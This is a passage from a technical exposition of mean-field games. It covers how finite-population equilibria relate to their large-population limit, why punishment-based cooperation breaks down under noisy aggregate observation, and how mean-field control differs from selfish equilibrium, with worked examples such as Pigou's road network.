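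This is the instability of the agents who copy the majority, now with a cost attached.

A discount factor $\gamma$ in a stationary equilibrium has much the same role as the horizon. Suppose the population map is non-expansive, meaning that two populations which use the same policy never move further apart. The sampling errors then add up instead of multiplying, so after $t$ steps the crowd is off by at most order $(t+1)/\sqrt N$. The resulting bound on exploitability is of order

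$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\sqrt N}.$$

The bound has three factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$. One comes from adding up rewards over time, one from the growing error in the crowd, and one from the effect of that error on the deviating agent's own state. Up to constants, the bound is $1{,}000/\sqrt N$ for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $1{,}000{,}000/\sqrt N$ for $\gamma = 0.99$.

Without the non-expansive condition, Yardim and colleagues construct games in which the limiting equilibrium has exploitability at least of order $N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}$, for any $\gamma$ above $1/\sqrt2$. This rate is $1/\sqrt N$ at $\gamma = 1/\sqrt2$, and it shrinks more slowly with $N$ as agents become more patient. Halving a $1/\sqrt N$ bound takes four times as many agents, while halving this one takes about 96 times as many at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about $6 \times 10^{20}$ times as many at $\gamma = 0.99$.

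These are worst cases, and a game whose crowd corrects its own imbalances is far from them. Before relying on the equilibrium policy in a finite game, a modeller can check in the limiting game whether a small imbalance in the crowd grows or shrinks under that policy. All of these bounds also assume that the mean-field equilibrium is already known, and computing it can be hard.

### Do the finite game's equilibria approach the limit?

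The epsilon-Nash theorem starts from a mean-field equilibrium, so it doesn't show whether the finite game has other equilibria quite different from that one. To find out, one has to start from exact equilibria of the $N$-agent game and let $N$ grow.

If all the agents in the gathering game see all the starting points, then in equilibrium each walks a fraction $(1-1/N)/(2-1/N)$ of the way to the average $\bar z$ of those points. In the limit, $\bar z$ is 0 and the fraction is one half. The mean squared difference between an agent's walk and the limiting one is about $1/(4N)$, so the typical difference is 0.05 with 100 agents and 0.005 with 10,000.

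*Convergence of Large Population Games to Mean Field Games* (Laurière and Tangpi, 2022) proves a bound of order $1/N$ on this mean squared difference for general linear-quadratic games, in which agents have linear dynamics and quadratic costs. It also proves slower convergence rates for a much wider class of games, including those in which agents respond to the distribution of the others' actions. The theorems require either a short horizon or additional monotonicity conditions.

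Their equilibria are open-loop: each agent commits to a plan that depends on the random shocks but not on how the others behave. If one agent deviates, the others carry on as planned. Possamaï and Tangpi (2023), in *On the population size in stochastic differential games*, describe such an equilibrium by a system of $N$ coupled equations, one for each agent's value. The unknowns also include the sensitivity of every agent's value to every agent's noise, so there are 10,000 sensitivities for 100 agents. It is not obvious that a solution even exists. Laurière and Tangpi treat the $N$ agents' equations as weakly coupled particles and extend the twin argument to equations that run both forward and backward in time.

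In a closed-loop equilibrium, agents respond to one another's current states, so an agent who deviates must account for the reactions of the $N-1$ others. If each reaction is of order $1/N$, together they shift the crowd's average behaviour by only order $1/N$, and she can ignore them in the limit. The hard part is to prove that the reactions are that weak, because the definition of a Nash equilibrium allows the others to react strongly to a single agent, for example to punish her.

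Daniel Lacker proved the most general results of this kind, for open-loop equilibria in 2016 and for closed-loop equilibria in 2018. According to Cecchin and colleagues, he showed for games with noise in every agent's motion that every limit of the finite games' equilibria is what he calls a weak solution, a mean-field equilibrium in which the population flow itself may be random. For example, a coin toss may decide which of two flows occurs, though some weak solutions are more complicated. If the mean-field equilibrium is unique, there is nothing to randomise over, so the finite equilibria converge to it. Lacker's method does not require uniqueness, but Laurière and Tangpi point out that it gives no rate of convergence.

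### The master equation

A mean-field equilibrium describes one flow from one starting distribution. Agents in a finite game who can see the population need a policy for every distribution they might encounter, because random fluctuations will move the population away from any particular flow. The master equation provides such a policy. Its unknown is $U(t,x,\mu)$, the value at time $t$ of being in state $x$ when the population distribution is $\mu$.

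For the continuous-time game with running reward $f(x,\mu)$, in which agents choose their velocity, the master equation is

$$-\frac{\partial U}{\partial t} = f + \frac12\Big(\frac{\partial U}{\partial x}\Big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\frac{\partial^2 U}{\partial x^2} + \int \Big( \frac{\partial U}{\partial y}(t,y,\mu)\, D(y) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\frac{\partial D}{\partial y}(y) \Big)\,\mu(dy).$$

The terms before the integral form the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation for one agent. The integral accounts for the movement of the crowd. $D(y)$ measures how much the value at $x$ changes if the agents at $y$ move slightly, and $\partial U/\partial y$ is the velocity that those agents choose.

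In the gathering game over time without noise, where agents pay $\lambda(X_T - m)^2/2$ at the end, the solution is

$$U(t,x,\mu) = -\frac{\lambda\,(x-m)^2}{2\,(1+\lambda(T-t))},$$

where $m$ is the mean of $\mu$. The integral vanishes because everyone moves toward $m$ at a speed proportional to their distance from it, so the average velocity is zero. The resulting policy is to walk toward wherever the centre of the crowd is now.

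In *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games*, Cardaliaguet, Delarue and colleagues (2015) used this equation to prove convergence for closed-loop equilibria. They insert the empirical distribution of the other agents into $U$ and show that the result almost satisfies the equations for the $N$-agent equilibrium, because one agent's move changes the distribution by only $1/N$. The values of the finite game must therefore be close to $U$, and the equilibrium policies close to the policy derived from it.

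The theorem gives a convergence rate, holds for any horizon and allows common noise, but the convergence is for the average over all agents. It requires $U$ to be smooth, which the Lasry-Lions monotonicity condition guarantees for sufficiently regular games. Earlier proofs covered only special cases, such as games with finitely many states and a short horizon.

### Which equilibrium do finite games select?

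If the limiting game has several equilibria, $U$ cannot be smooth, since a smooth $U$ would determine a single flow from each starting distribution. In the game of Cecchin and colleagues, each agent holds option $+1$ or $-1$ and chooses the rate $a$ at which she switches. Switching at rate $a$ lowers her payoff by $a^2/2$ per unit of time. At the end, an agent with option $x$ receives $mx$, where $m$ is the average of all agents' options. This final payoff rewards agents for being in the majority, which violates monotonicity.

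Take a game of length $T = 2$ that starts with 60% of the agents at $+1$, so that $m = 0.2$. The consistency condition for the final average $M$ reduces to

$$4M^3 - 3M = 0.2,$$

which has the solutions 0.90, $-0.07$ and $-0.83$. The limiting game therefore has three equilibria, which end with 95%, 47% and 8% of the agents at $+1$. In the last one, everyone expects the majority to change sides, so those at $+1$ pay to switch and the majority does change sides. Each of the three policies is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of the finite game with epsilon tending to zero.

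The finite game in which agents see the current count has only one equilibrium for each $N$, and in it an agent who holds the majority option never switches. Cecchin and colleagues prove this by working backward from time $T$, when the majority option is strictly better, and showing that it is also strictly better at all earlier times. An initial majority can therefore only grow. As $N$ increases, the equilibria converge to the flow that ends at 95%. Away from an even split, the error is of order $1/N$ in the agents' values and $1/\sqrt N$ in their paths.

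The reversal that works in the limit relies on a forecast that agents can't check against the crowd's behaviour. In the finite game, the policies depend on the count itself, so agents don't act on a forecast that the count contradicts.

At an even split, $U$ jumps. With two units of time left, holding $+1$ is worth 0.63 more than holding $-1$ if slightly more than half the agents hold $+1$, and 0.63 less if slightly less than half do. The constants in the error bounds grow without limit as the starting point approaches this jump. In simulations, a population that starts exactly at the jump goes to each side with probability 1/2. Cecchin and colleagues did not prove this for their game, but François Delarue and Rinel Foguen Tchuendom proved a similar result for a linear-quadratic game. The limit is then a random flow, as Lacker's theorem allows, and the equilibrium in which the split stays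 even does not occur.

There is no simple rule for which equilibrium the finite games select. In the two-option game, the selected flow minimises a single cost function for the whole population, but in Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom's game, the selected flows do not minimise the representative agent's cost. Cecchin and colleagues also mention a class of games about when to stop, studied by Marcel Nutz and co-authors, in which some mean-field equilibria are always limits of finite equilibria, some may be, and others never are. If agents have only finitely many actions, the finite games can have several equilibria even when the limit has one, and some sequences of these equilibria never approach the limiting one.

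The two-option game has one finite equilibrium partly because it runs in continuous time. Höfer, Soner and Yılmaz (2025), in *Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discrete Finite-Player and Mean-Field Games*, show that finite games with discrete time steps can have several closed-loop equilibria, but have only one if the steps are short enough. The result requires a strongly convex cost of switching quickly and some regularity, but not monotonicity. In the two-option game with steps of length $h$, switching with probability $p$ in one step would cost $p^2/(2h)$. Switching is never worth more than 2, so an agent would choose $p$ no larger than $2h$. With $h = 0.01$, at most 2% of the agents would be expected to switch in any step, so a wrong guess about the others' next moves would hardly matter. With long steps, many agents can switch at once, and each has to guess what the rest will do.

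For short time steps and a short horizon, Höfer and colleagues also prove that the finite equilibria converge to the mean-field equilibrium as $N$ grows. They need the short horizon for the same reason that the jump appears in the two-option game, where a population that starts evenly split has one mean-field equilibrium up to $T = 1/2$ and three for any longer horizon.

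## What happens to strategies that reward or punish particular agents?

The convergence results for finite games require that a single agent's deviation have little effect on what the others do. Threats break this condition because they make the others react strongly to a deviation. In a finite game, a policy such as "cooperate until somebody cheats" can form a Nash equilibrium no matter how many agents there are. This policy has no counterpart in the mean-field game, where one cheater leaves the population distribution unchanged.

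### A threat that works for any finite number of agents

*Discrete Mean Field Games* (Doncel, Gast and Gaujal, 2019) gives an example based on the prisoner's dilemma. In every round, each of $N$ agents cooperates or defects. If $m$ is the share who cooperate, a cooperator earns $2m$ and a defector earns $1 + 2m$. A defector therefore earns 1 more than a cooperator at any given $m$, but everyone earns 2 if all cooperate and only 1 if all defect.

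Suppose every agent follows a trigger strategy, cooperating until anyone defects and then defecting forever. An agent who defects first earns about 3 in that round and 1 in every later round. With a discount factor $\gamma$, its discounted average payoff is $3(1-\gamma) + \gamma$ per round, compared with 2 for cooperating, so cooperation is an equilibrium if $\gamma$ is at least 1/2. At $\gamma = 0.9$, defecting brings an average of 1.2. The condition on $\gamma$ does not depend on the number of agents, so the threat works as well among a million agents as among three.

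In the limit, the share of cooperators is still exactly 1 after one agent defects, so the others keep cooperating and the defector earns 3 in every round. The policy is therefore not optimal against the flow it produces, and the only mean-field equilibrium is for everyone to defect.

The finite game has many more equilibria of this kind. The agents can agree to defect for the first $k$ rounds and cooperate afterwards, again under the threat of permanent defection, and each then earns an average of $1 + \gamma^k$. In the limit, an agent who defects throughout earns $1 + 2\gamma^k$ against any of these policies, so none of them is an equilibrium. The finite-game equilibria are instances of the folk theorem, by which sufficiently patient players of a repeated game can sustain any feasible payoffs that all of them prefer to those of the one-shot equilibrium. Doncel and colleagues conclude that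 the theorem does not carry over to the mean-field limit.

Agents can carry out these threats without knowing who defected, because they only need to know whether anyone did. Dropping agents' identities therefore preserves the equilibria that the threats support. The second step of the approximation eliminates these equilibria because it treats one defector in a million as none.

These strategies also don't need memory or simultaneous moves. In a continuous-time version, the agents revise their choices one at a time, each about once per unit of time, and cooperate only if everyone is currently cooperating. Each agent's cost per unit of time is 1 if everyone cooperates and 2 if everyone defects. A lone defector has no cost at first, but her cost rises towards 2 as the others revise their choices. With a discount rate $\beta$, her total cost is about $2/(\beta(\beta+1))$, compared with $1/\beta$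 for cooperating, so the threat deters defection if $\beta < 1$.

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a known final date rules out cooperation, because everyone defects at the end, therefore also just before it, and so on back to the start. Doncel and colleagues get around this by adding a third action, "punish". If all the others defect, or all punish, the best reply is to do the same. Everyone does worse when all punish than when all defect, so agents can threaten punishment even near the end. They then cooperate early on and defect later. In the mean-field limit, however, cooperating is not a best reply to any distribution.

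The threat is much less useful in practice than its independence of $N$ suggests, because accidental defections also trigger it. If each agent defects by mistake with probability 0.1% per round, cooperation lasts about ten rounds on average among 100 agents, but almost always ends in the first round among 10,000.

### Watching the others for long enough

In the game of Doncel and colleagues, agents choose their states directly, so the others can see a defection immediately. When every agent's motion is noisy and the game has a fixed end, Lacker's convergence theorem excludes equilibria that rely on punishing defectors, even if agents remember everyone's past positions. Cardaliaguet and Rainer's *An example of multiple mean field limits in ergodic differential games* (2019) shows that this no longer holds if agents care about their average cost over an infinite time.

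In one example, agents move around with noise and observe one another's positions but not one another's controls. Each agent's cost is the sum of a term for her own effort and location and a term $F(m)$ that depends only on where the others are. $F$ could be pollution from everyone's driving, which harms all drivers equally. No driver can reduce her own exposure by driving less, so $F$ does not affect the mean-field equilibrium, which is unique. A planner would take $F$ into account and achieve a strictly lower cost, unless $F$ is constant.

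Cardaliaguet and Rainer prove that, for arbitrarily small epsilon, the finite games have epsilon-Nash equilibria whose costs converge to any chosen value from the planner's cost up to the cost of individually optimal behaviour under the worst possible $F$. The mean-field cost is only one value in this range.

The other agents can detect an agent's drift despite the noise if they observe her for long enough. If her position follows $dX = a\,dt + dB$, her average velocity over a time $T$ estimates $a$ with a typical error of $1/\sqrt T$. A drift of 0.1 is undetectable after one unit of time, when the error is 1, but obvious after 10,000 units, when the error is 0.01. A finite period of observation does not affect a long-run average cost, so the other agents can wait until the evidence is clear and then move to a distribution that makes $F$ nearly as large as possible.

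### Noise that hides a single agent

Economists knew about this discontinuity well before mean-field games existed. Levine and Pesendorfer (1995), in *When Are Agents Negligible?*, call it a paradox because a dynamic game with finitely many agents can have radically different equilibria from one with a continuum of agents, no matter how many agents the finite game has. One of their examples is corporate takeovers.

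Suppose 10,000 people each own one share of a company. A share is worth 10 now and will be worth 15 after a takeover. A bidder offers 12 per share, on condition that at least half the owners sell. If the owners are modeled as a continuum, an owner who expects the bid to succeed keeps her share and gets 15, so the bid cannot succeed. With 10,000 owners, the bid can succeed in an equilibrium where exactly 5,000 particular owners sell. Each of them sells for 12 because she knows that the bid would otherwise fail and her share would be worth only 10. The same argument works with a million owners.

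Suppose that each acceptance letter gets lost with probability 5%. If 5,000 or more owners try to sell, the number of letters that arrive has a standard deviation of about 15 or more, so the chance that one particular letter is decisive is below 3%. Selling gains an owner 2 if her letter is decisive and loses her 3 if the bid would have succeeded anyway. She is therefore willing to sell only if the chance of success without her is below 2%, so the bid nearly always fails, as in the continuum.

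Levine and Pesendorfer show that the paradox disappears if agents observe one another's actions with noise and the aggregate noise does not vanish too quickly as the population grows. Independent mistakes meet this requirement because the random variation in the share of defectors shrinks only like $1/\sqrt N$, which masks an individual's influence of order $1/N$. If each agent defects by accident with probability 1%, the share among 10,000 agents typically varies by 0.1 percentage points, ten times the effect of one deliberate defection.

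This argument depends on the others seeing only a total. *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* (Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, 1998) drops that assumption. In its model, one large player faces many small ones and gets a separate noisy observation of each. The equilibria still converge to those of the continuum game if the large player's number of available actions stays bounded as the number of small players grows. A government that sees every tax return but can only choose one of ten tax rates has too few possible responses to make each taxpayer's honesty matter. The condition fails if the government can fine taxpayers one by one, since each additional taxpayer doubles the number of possible combinations of fines.

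Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, measure an agent's visibility with differential privacy, a concept from computer science used to protect people in published statistics. In its simplest form, a signal has privacy level $\eta$ if a change in one agent's action changes the probability of any event by a factor of at most $e^{\eta}$. If $\eta$ is small, other agents can't learn much from the signal about what any individual did, so they can't reliably punish her for it.

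In the prisoner's dilemma above, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the future under full cooperation is worth $2 \times 0.9/0.1 = 18$. All payoffs in this game are at least zero, so one defection reduces the expected value of that future by at most a fraction $1 - e^{-\eta}$, which is less than $\eta$. A defector therefore gains 1 now and loses less than $18\eta$ later, so cooperation cannot be an equilibrium if $\eta$ is below 1/18. Suppose the agents see the number of defectors with a random error that averages 100 in size and follows a Laplace distribution, a standard choice in privacy. Then $\eta = 0.01$, and a defection reduces the defector's future payoff by less than 0.18. In a population of a million, an error of 100 changes the observed share of defectors by only 0.01 percentage points.

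Pai and colleagues prove that, for a fixed discount factor and sufficiently private signals, in every equilibrium of the repeated game, agents play an approximate equilibrium of the one-shot game in each period. They also argue that many ways of monitoring a population become more private as it grows, even if they weren't designed to. The result is quantitative, so it can apply to a particular finite population, whereas earlier theorems covered only the limit.

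### An approximation that holds for all equilibria at once

Another difficulty arises if the agents' policies change with $N$. Propagation of chaos describes a large population that uses a given policy, but an equilibrium policy depends on the size of the population and may react more and more sharply as $N$ grows. *Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics* (Iijima and Oyama, 2025) shows that noisy observation solves this problem too.

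In their model, agents leave at random, each after one unit of time on average, and a newcomer who replaces one makes a single irreversible choice. In one example, the choice is whether to contribute to a public good. Everybody's reward per unit of time is the share $x$ of contributors, and contributing costs $c$. If newcomers see $x$ exactly, they can all follow the rule "contribute only if everyone else does". After one person free-rides, no later newcomer contributes, and $x$ falls like $e^{-t}$. With a discount rate $r$, free-riding is then worth $(1+r)/(2+r)$ and contributing is worth $1-c$. The rule is therefore an equilibrium in large populations if

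$$c < \frac{1}{2+r}.$$

For very patient agents, this covers any cost below half the value of the public good.

Suppose instead that each newcomer asks ten randomly chosen agents and contributes only if all ten do. A single free-rider among 10,000 agents appears in a sample with probability 0.1%. If a share $x$ of agents contribute, a newcomer contributes with probability $x^{10}$, which changes gradually with $x$, whereas under exact observation the probability jumps from 0 to 1 at $x = 1$. Any other rule based on the sample also produces a gradual response. Iijima and Oyama assume that the probability distribution of the signal changes by at most a constant times the change in $x$. Every policy's response, averaged over the noise, then has the same Lipschitz constant, however abrupt the policy.

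They then prove that, up to a fixed time $T$, the probability that the population strays more than a given distance from its mean-field path is at most $e^{-CN}$, with the same constant $C$ for every policy. Since the bound covers all policies, it covers all equilibria, including those that exist only for particular values of $N$. So in a large population, each agent's equilibrium choice would be nearly optimal if the agent had no effect on anyone else. Once $N$ is large enough, nobody contributes to the public good in any equilibrium.

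Random differences in the agents' tastes, which many earlier models used to smooth out behaviour, would not have the same effect. They smooth out the combined behaviour of many short-sighted agents, but a forward-looking agent's future rewards can still jump when one more agent free-rides.

Noise can also leave only one equilibrium when agents want to coordinate. In the messaging-app game, adopting costs 0.3 and is worth the share of people who adopt, so there is one equilibrium where everyone adopts and another where no one does. Suppose newcomers choose once, as in Iijima and Oyama's model, are patient, and observe the current share with a small error. If the population is large enough, they all adopt in the only equilibrium. Suppose instead that newcomers adopted only above some threshold share $z$. A newcomer who sees a share close to $z$ cannot tell whether it is about to rise to 1 or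 fall to 0. Iijima and Oyama show that she assigns probability $1-z$ to a rise and $z$ to a fall. The share at the random time when she leaves is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. This exceeds the cost of 0.3, so she would adopt even slightly below $z$, and the threshold cannot be an equilibrium. If adopting cost more than 0.5, no one would adopt.

This result requires a population that is large relative to the precision of the signal. If the population size is fixed and the error is small enough, observation is effectively exact and the many equilibria return.

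### How much information a large group needs

The results so far mostly fix the agents' patience and let the population grow. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, instead ask which combinations of population size, patience and information allow cooperation. They assume that each player's action produces a random outcome, independently of the other players' outcomes. For example, a player who means to cooperate may defect by mistake. After each round, everyone sees a signal that depends on the outcomes but not directly on the actions.

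The signal's channel capacity $C$, a measure from information theory, is the most that the signal can reduce uncertainty about the players' outcomes, on average. A signal with $k$ possible values has a capacity of at most $\log k$, so a yes-or-no signal has a capacity of at most one bit. The per-capita channel capacity $C/N$ is the information per round for each of the $N$ players in the group.

Suppose that every outcome has a probability of at least $p$ under any action, and that a player's payoffs in one round range over an interval of length $R$. Then in every Nash equilibrium, the average gain that players could make by deviating in a single round, ignoring the consequences, is at most

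$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{C}{N}}\;\cdot\;\frac{\sqrt2\,(1-2p)}{p}\;\cdot R .$$

When the capacity per player is much smaller than $1-\gamma$, this bound is close to zero, and the players behave almost as if there were no future.

The proof has three steps. The signal can reveal a player's action only through her outcome, so her influence on the signal is small if the signal contains little information about that outcome. Because the outcomes are independent, the information about individual players adds up to at most $C$, an average of at most $C/N$ each. Finally, the strongest incentive that a given influence can create grows only like $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. A review could cover about $T = 1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds of a patient player's conduct, but luck over those rounds produces random variation of order $\sqrt T$, so a single round decides the review with a probability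 of only about $1/\sqrt T$.

Suppose, for example, that each player earns the share of players who cooperate, minus 1/2 if she cooperates. The discount factor is 0.99 and the chance of a mistake is 10%. In a large group, a player gains about 1/2 in one round by defecting, and the highest and lowest payoffs differ by about 1.5. The theorem then limits the average share of players who cooperate if the signal is a single bit, and it gives the minimum information needed for full cooperation.

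| Players | Most cooperation possible with one bit per round | Least information for full cooperation, in bits per round |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 89% | 1.3 |
| 1 million | 28% | 13 |
| 10 million | 8.9% | 127 |
| 100 million | 2.8% | 1,265 |

These are bounds, and the level of cooperation actually possible may be much lower. The scaling matters more than the exact values, since the information needed grows in proportion to the population. Without mistakes, one bit recording whether anyone has defected would be enough for a group of any size, as in the trigger strategy.

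Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a near converse to the impossibility result. Cooperation is possible if $(1-\gamma)N\log N/C$ tends to zero, so the impossibility result can be improved by at most a factor of $\log N$. Their proof uses random audits that publish each player's outcome with probability $C/N$, up to a constant factor. Each player's future rewards depend only on her own audits over a long block of rounds. The factor $\log N$ arises because some honest player is more likely to have a terrible run of audits in a larger group, and the blocks must be long enough to make this rare.

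The theorem limits the average temptation across players, so one important player can still have strong incentives. If a single seller serves a million buyers and only the seller is tempted to cheat, one bit of information per round about the seller's quality can deter it from cheating.

### Collective and individual punishment

A group can use its information to punish the offender or everyone, as the trigger strategy does. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that collective punishment fails in large groups even if everyone sees every outcome. The best collective scheme punishes all players if the number of bad outcomes passes a threshold. If the threshold is low, the group is often punished when nobody has defected, and if it is high, one player's defection is very unlikely to affect whether the group is punished.

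In the numerical example, the incentive condition and the limit on expected punishment together determine how patient the players must be. The number of rounds that effectively matter to a player, $1/(1-\gamma)$, must be at least about 4 for 100 players, 6,000 for 1,000 players, and $10^{32}$ for 10,000 players.

Large groups that do cooperate tend to have records of what each member did. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe Quebec's federation of maple syrup producers, whose more than 7,000 members account for over 90% of Canadian production. The federation monitors each member's sales and can search violators' premises, impound their syrup, fine them and eventually seize their farms. A producer who considers selling on the side has reason to fear these penalties, but not a general breakdown of the cartel. Online ratings work similarly. When a signal has a separate entry for each member, its capacity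 grows with the group, so the information per member stays the same.

Even patient players cannot sustain cooperation without individual punishments if a few members always defect. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (2020), Sugaya and Wolitzky study anonymous games in which defectors always earn more than cooperators in the same round. Because players are anonymous, nobody can punish one without hurting others. The group also can't tell a rational player who always defects from one who would defect regardless of incentives. If it expects about 100 players of the second kind, give or take 10, one more barely changes how the others behave. Defecting therefore provokes almost no additional punishment and earns more in every round, so rational players almost always defect. This holds for any discount factor, even if everyone observes all actions perfectly.

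The mean-field description therefore suits settings in which people learn about one another through an aggregate, such as the traffic on a bridge, a market price or the stock of fish in a lake. One driver's choice is hidden in the ordinary variation in traffic, and punishing her isn't worthwhile at any realistic level of patience. The description is unreliable if the system keeps an accurate record of each agent and others act on it. The finite game may then have cooperative equilibria that the limiting game lacks, and a prediction of general defection could be badly wrong.

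A mean-field model can include some records of an agent's past behaviour if the modeller makes them part of the agent's state. Suppose buyers on a trading platform avoid sellers with poor ratings. A seller who cheats loses customers because her own rating falls, even though the distribution of ratings among a million sellers hardly changes. The representative seller can weigh this loss like any other consequence of her action. The mean-field limit excludes only punishments that require the whole population to change its behaviour because of one agent.

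## What changes when all the agents share one objective?

In a mean-field game, each agent looks for the policy that is best for herself. In mean-field control, a planner chooses one policy for everybody and tries to make the average reward as high as possible. Let $J(\pi,\mu)$ be the expected total reward of an agent who uses policy $\pi$ while the population follows the flow $\mu$, and let $\mu^\pi$ be the flow that arises when everyone uses $\pi$. A mean-field equilibrium satisfies

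$$J(\pi,\mu^{\pi}) \ge J(\pi',\mu^{\pi}) \quad\text{for every policy } \pi',$$

while the planner's policy satisfies

$$J(\pi,\mu^{\pi}) \ge J(\pi',\mu^{\pi'}) \quad\text{for every policy } \pi'.$$

A selfish agent treats the flow as fixed, because it stays the same when she alone switches to $\pi'$. The planner switches everyone at once, so the flow changes too.

An example named after the economist Arthur Pigou shows how much this can matter. Drivers choose between a wide road that always costs 1 and a narrow road that costs $x$, the fraction of drivers on it. The narrow road never costs more than the wide one, so in equilibrium everyone takes it and pays 1. A planner who sends a fraction $x$ of the drivers down the narrow road achieves an average cost of

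$$x\cdot x + (1-x)\cdot 1 = 1 - x + x^2,$$

which is lowest at $x = 1/2$, where it equals 3/4. Half the drivers then pay 1, as before, and the other half pay 1/2.

Selfish drivers don't reach this outcome because each ignores the delay she causes others. One more car on the narrow road adds $1/N$ to the cost of each of the roughly $xN$ cars there, which makes $x$ in total, however large $N$ is. Adding the driver's own cost of $x$ gives a full cost of $2x$, which equals the cost of the wide road at $x = 1/2$. A toll of 1/2 on the narrow road would therefore make selfish drivers split evenly. Each driver's total cost would be 1, including any toll, and if the operator shared out the proceeds equally, everyone would get 1/4 back.

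Without a toll, the planner's solution is not an equilibrium. If every driver tosses a fair coin to choose a road, the average travel time is 3/4, but a driver who always takes the narrow road averages about 1/2. Her gain is close to 1/4 in any large population, so the plan's exploitability does not vanish as $N$ grows. The plan works for a fleet of vehicles that follow instructions, but not for commuters who choose their own routes.

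How much agents lose by acting selfishly depends on the game. In the bridge-and-tunnel game, a planner would put a quarter of the drivers on the bridge instead of half, which cuts the average journey from 20 minutes to 18.75. If the travel time on Pigou's narrow road were $x^{10}$ instead of $x$, the equilibrium average would still be 1, but the planner could bring it down to 0.28. In the gathering game, agents lose nothing by acting selfishly. A small shift in the crowd's average position helps the people on one side exactly as much as it hurts those on the other, so the effects on others that selfish agents ignore add up to zero.

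### A decision process over distributions

In a Markov decision process, one decision-maker repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. The next state depends only on the current state and action, and possibly on chance. A team whose members all see everything can be treated as one such process, run by a central controller, but a large team has too many joint states and actions for this to be practical. If the members see only part of the situation, the general problem is NEXP-complete, as *A Survey on Large-Population Systems and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Tahir and colleagues, 2022) explains, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

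In the mean-field limit there is a much simpler process, whose state is the population distribution. Gu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL*, work it out for multi-agent reinforcement learning (the MARL of the title), in which agents learn policies by trial and error. The planner's action is a rule $h$ that gives each individual state $x$ a probability $h(a\mid x)$ for each action $a$. If the distribution is $\mu$, the average reward and the next distribution are

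$$\bar r(\mu,h) = \sum_{x,a}\mu(x)\,h(a\mid x)\,r(x,a,\mu), \qquad \Phi(\mu,h)(y) = \sum_{x,a}\mu(x)\,h(a\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,a,\mu).$$

Gu and colleagues also let the rewards and transitions depend on the distribution of actions. The most the planner can achieve from $\mu$ onwards satisfies the Bellman equation

$$V(\mu) = \max_h\big[\,\bar r(\mu,h) + \gamma\,V(\Phi(\mu,h))\,\big].$$

For example, suppose a planner directs the theatre audience, for whom a minute of waiting costs 1 and a minute in the doorway costs 4 times the share of the audience there. The state is the share $y$ still inside. In the third and last minute everyone has to leave, at a total cost of $4y^2$. In the second, if a share $s$ leaves, the remaining cost is

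$$4s^2 + (y-s) + 4(y-s)^2 .$$

This is lowest at $s = y/2 + 1/16$ (or at $s = y$, if less than an eighth of the audience is left), and the minimum is $2y^2 + y/2 - 1/32$. In the first minute the planner therefore chooses the share $y$ that stays to minimise $4(1-y)^2 + y + 2y^2 + y/2 - 1/32$, which gives $y = 13/24$. The shares that leave in the three minutes are 11/24, 8/24 and 5/24, so departures are more spread out than in equilibrium. The average cost is 2.21, compared with 2.33 in equilibrium.

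The equation has to use distributions because the choice for one group of agents changes the costs of the others. In the mean-field game, the representative agent could solve her problem state by state because the flow was fixed. This method fails for the planner even in Pigou's example, where all the drivers start in one state. An equation for an individual driver would pick the road with the lower cost, so it could never produce the planner's even split, in which one road costs twice as much as the other. Gu and colleagues note that distributions over states and actions are the smallest space on which this backward reasoning works.

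The new process is deterministic, because individual randomness averages out, but its states and actions are continuous. The learning algorithm of Gu and colleagues covers the pairs $(\mu,h)$ with a grid. It tries a pair near each grid point, records the reward and the next distribution, and then applies the Bellman equation repeatedly, interpolating between grid points. One visit to each point is enough because nothing is random. The number of samples does not depend on the number of agents, but the grid grows quickly with the number of states and actions available to each agent. With five states and three actions, a pair $(\mu,h)$ has 14 free coordinates, so a grid with ten values per coordinate would have $10^{14}$ points.

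Carmona and Laurière describe the current methods for mean-field control. One divides the set of distributions into a grid and learns a table of values on it. For linear dynamics and quadratic costs, they instead use policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters step by step in the direction that improves the result. They give versions for a simulator of the limiting model and for one that can only simulate a finite population. They also include common noise, in which case the Bellman equation averages $V$ over the possible shocks.

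### What the agents need to know

In the model of Gu and colleagues, a central controller observes the population distribution and tells each agent how to act in its state. Without common noise, nobody has to observe the distribution while the plan is running, because the planner can compute in advance how it will change. Each member of the theatre audience needs only a clock and the instruction to leave with probability 11/24 in the first minute, 8/13 in the second and 1 in the third.

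With 100 people, the share still inside after the first minute typically differs from 13/24 by 5 percentage points. Adjusting the second minute's probability to the actual share would lower the average cost by only about 0.0003, because the costs are smooth and the correction is small. But suppose the door sometimes jams for the first minute, leaving everyone inside at the start of the second. Using the precomputed probability of 8/13 then raises the average cost by 0.02 compared with the best response to a full theatre. That loss is the same for an audience of a million, so under common noise the agents need to observe either the distribution or the shock.

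The agents must also all have the same plan. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that a game with a common payoff is a single decision process for a central planner but not for agents who learn independently. Treating the game as a single decision process gives the right optimal value but doesn't determine which of several optimal joint actions the agents will choose. For example, if everybody has to drive on the same side of the road, left and right are equally good, but the population does very badly if half the drivers have learned to drive on the left and half on the right.

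### How good is the plan with finitely many agents?

Gu and colleagues bound the loss from using the limiting plan for $N$ agents. Let $J_N(\pi)$ be the average reward per agent when all $N$ use $\pi$, and $V(\pi)$ its value in the limit. They prove that these differ by at most $C/\sqrt N$ for every policy in a certain class. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy in the limit and $\tilde\pi$ is the best one for $N$ agents, then

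$$J_N(\pi^*) \ge V(\pi^*) - \frac{C}{\sqrt N} \ge V(\tilde\pi) - \frac{C}{\sqrt N} \ge J_N(\tilde\pi) - \frac{2C}{\sqrt N}.$$

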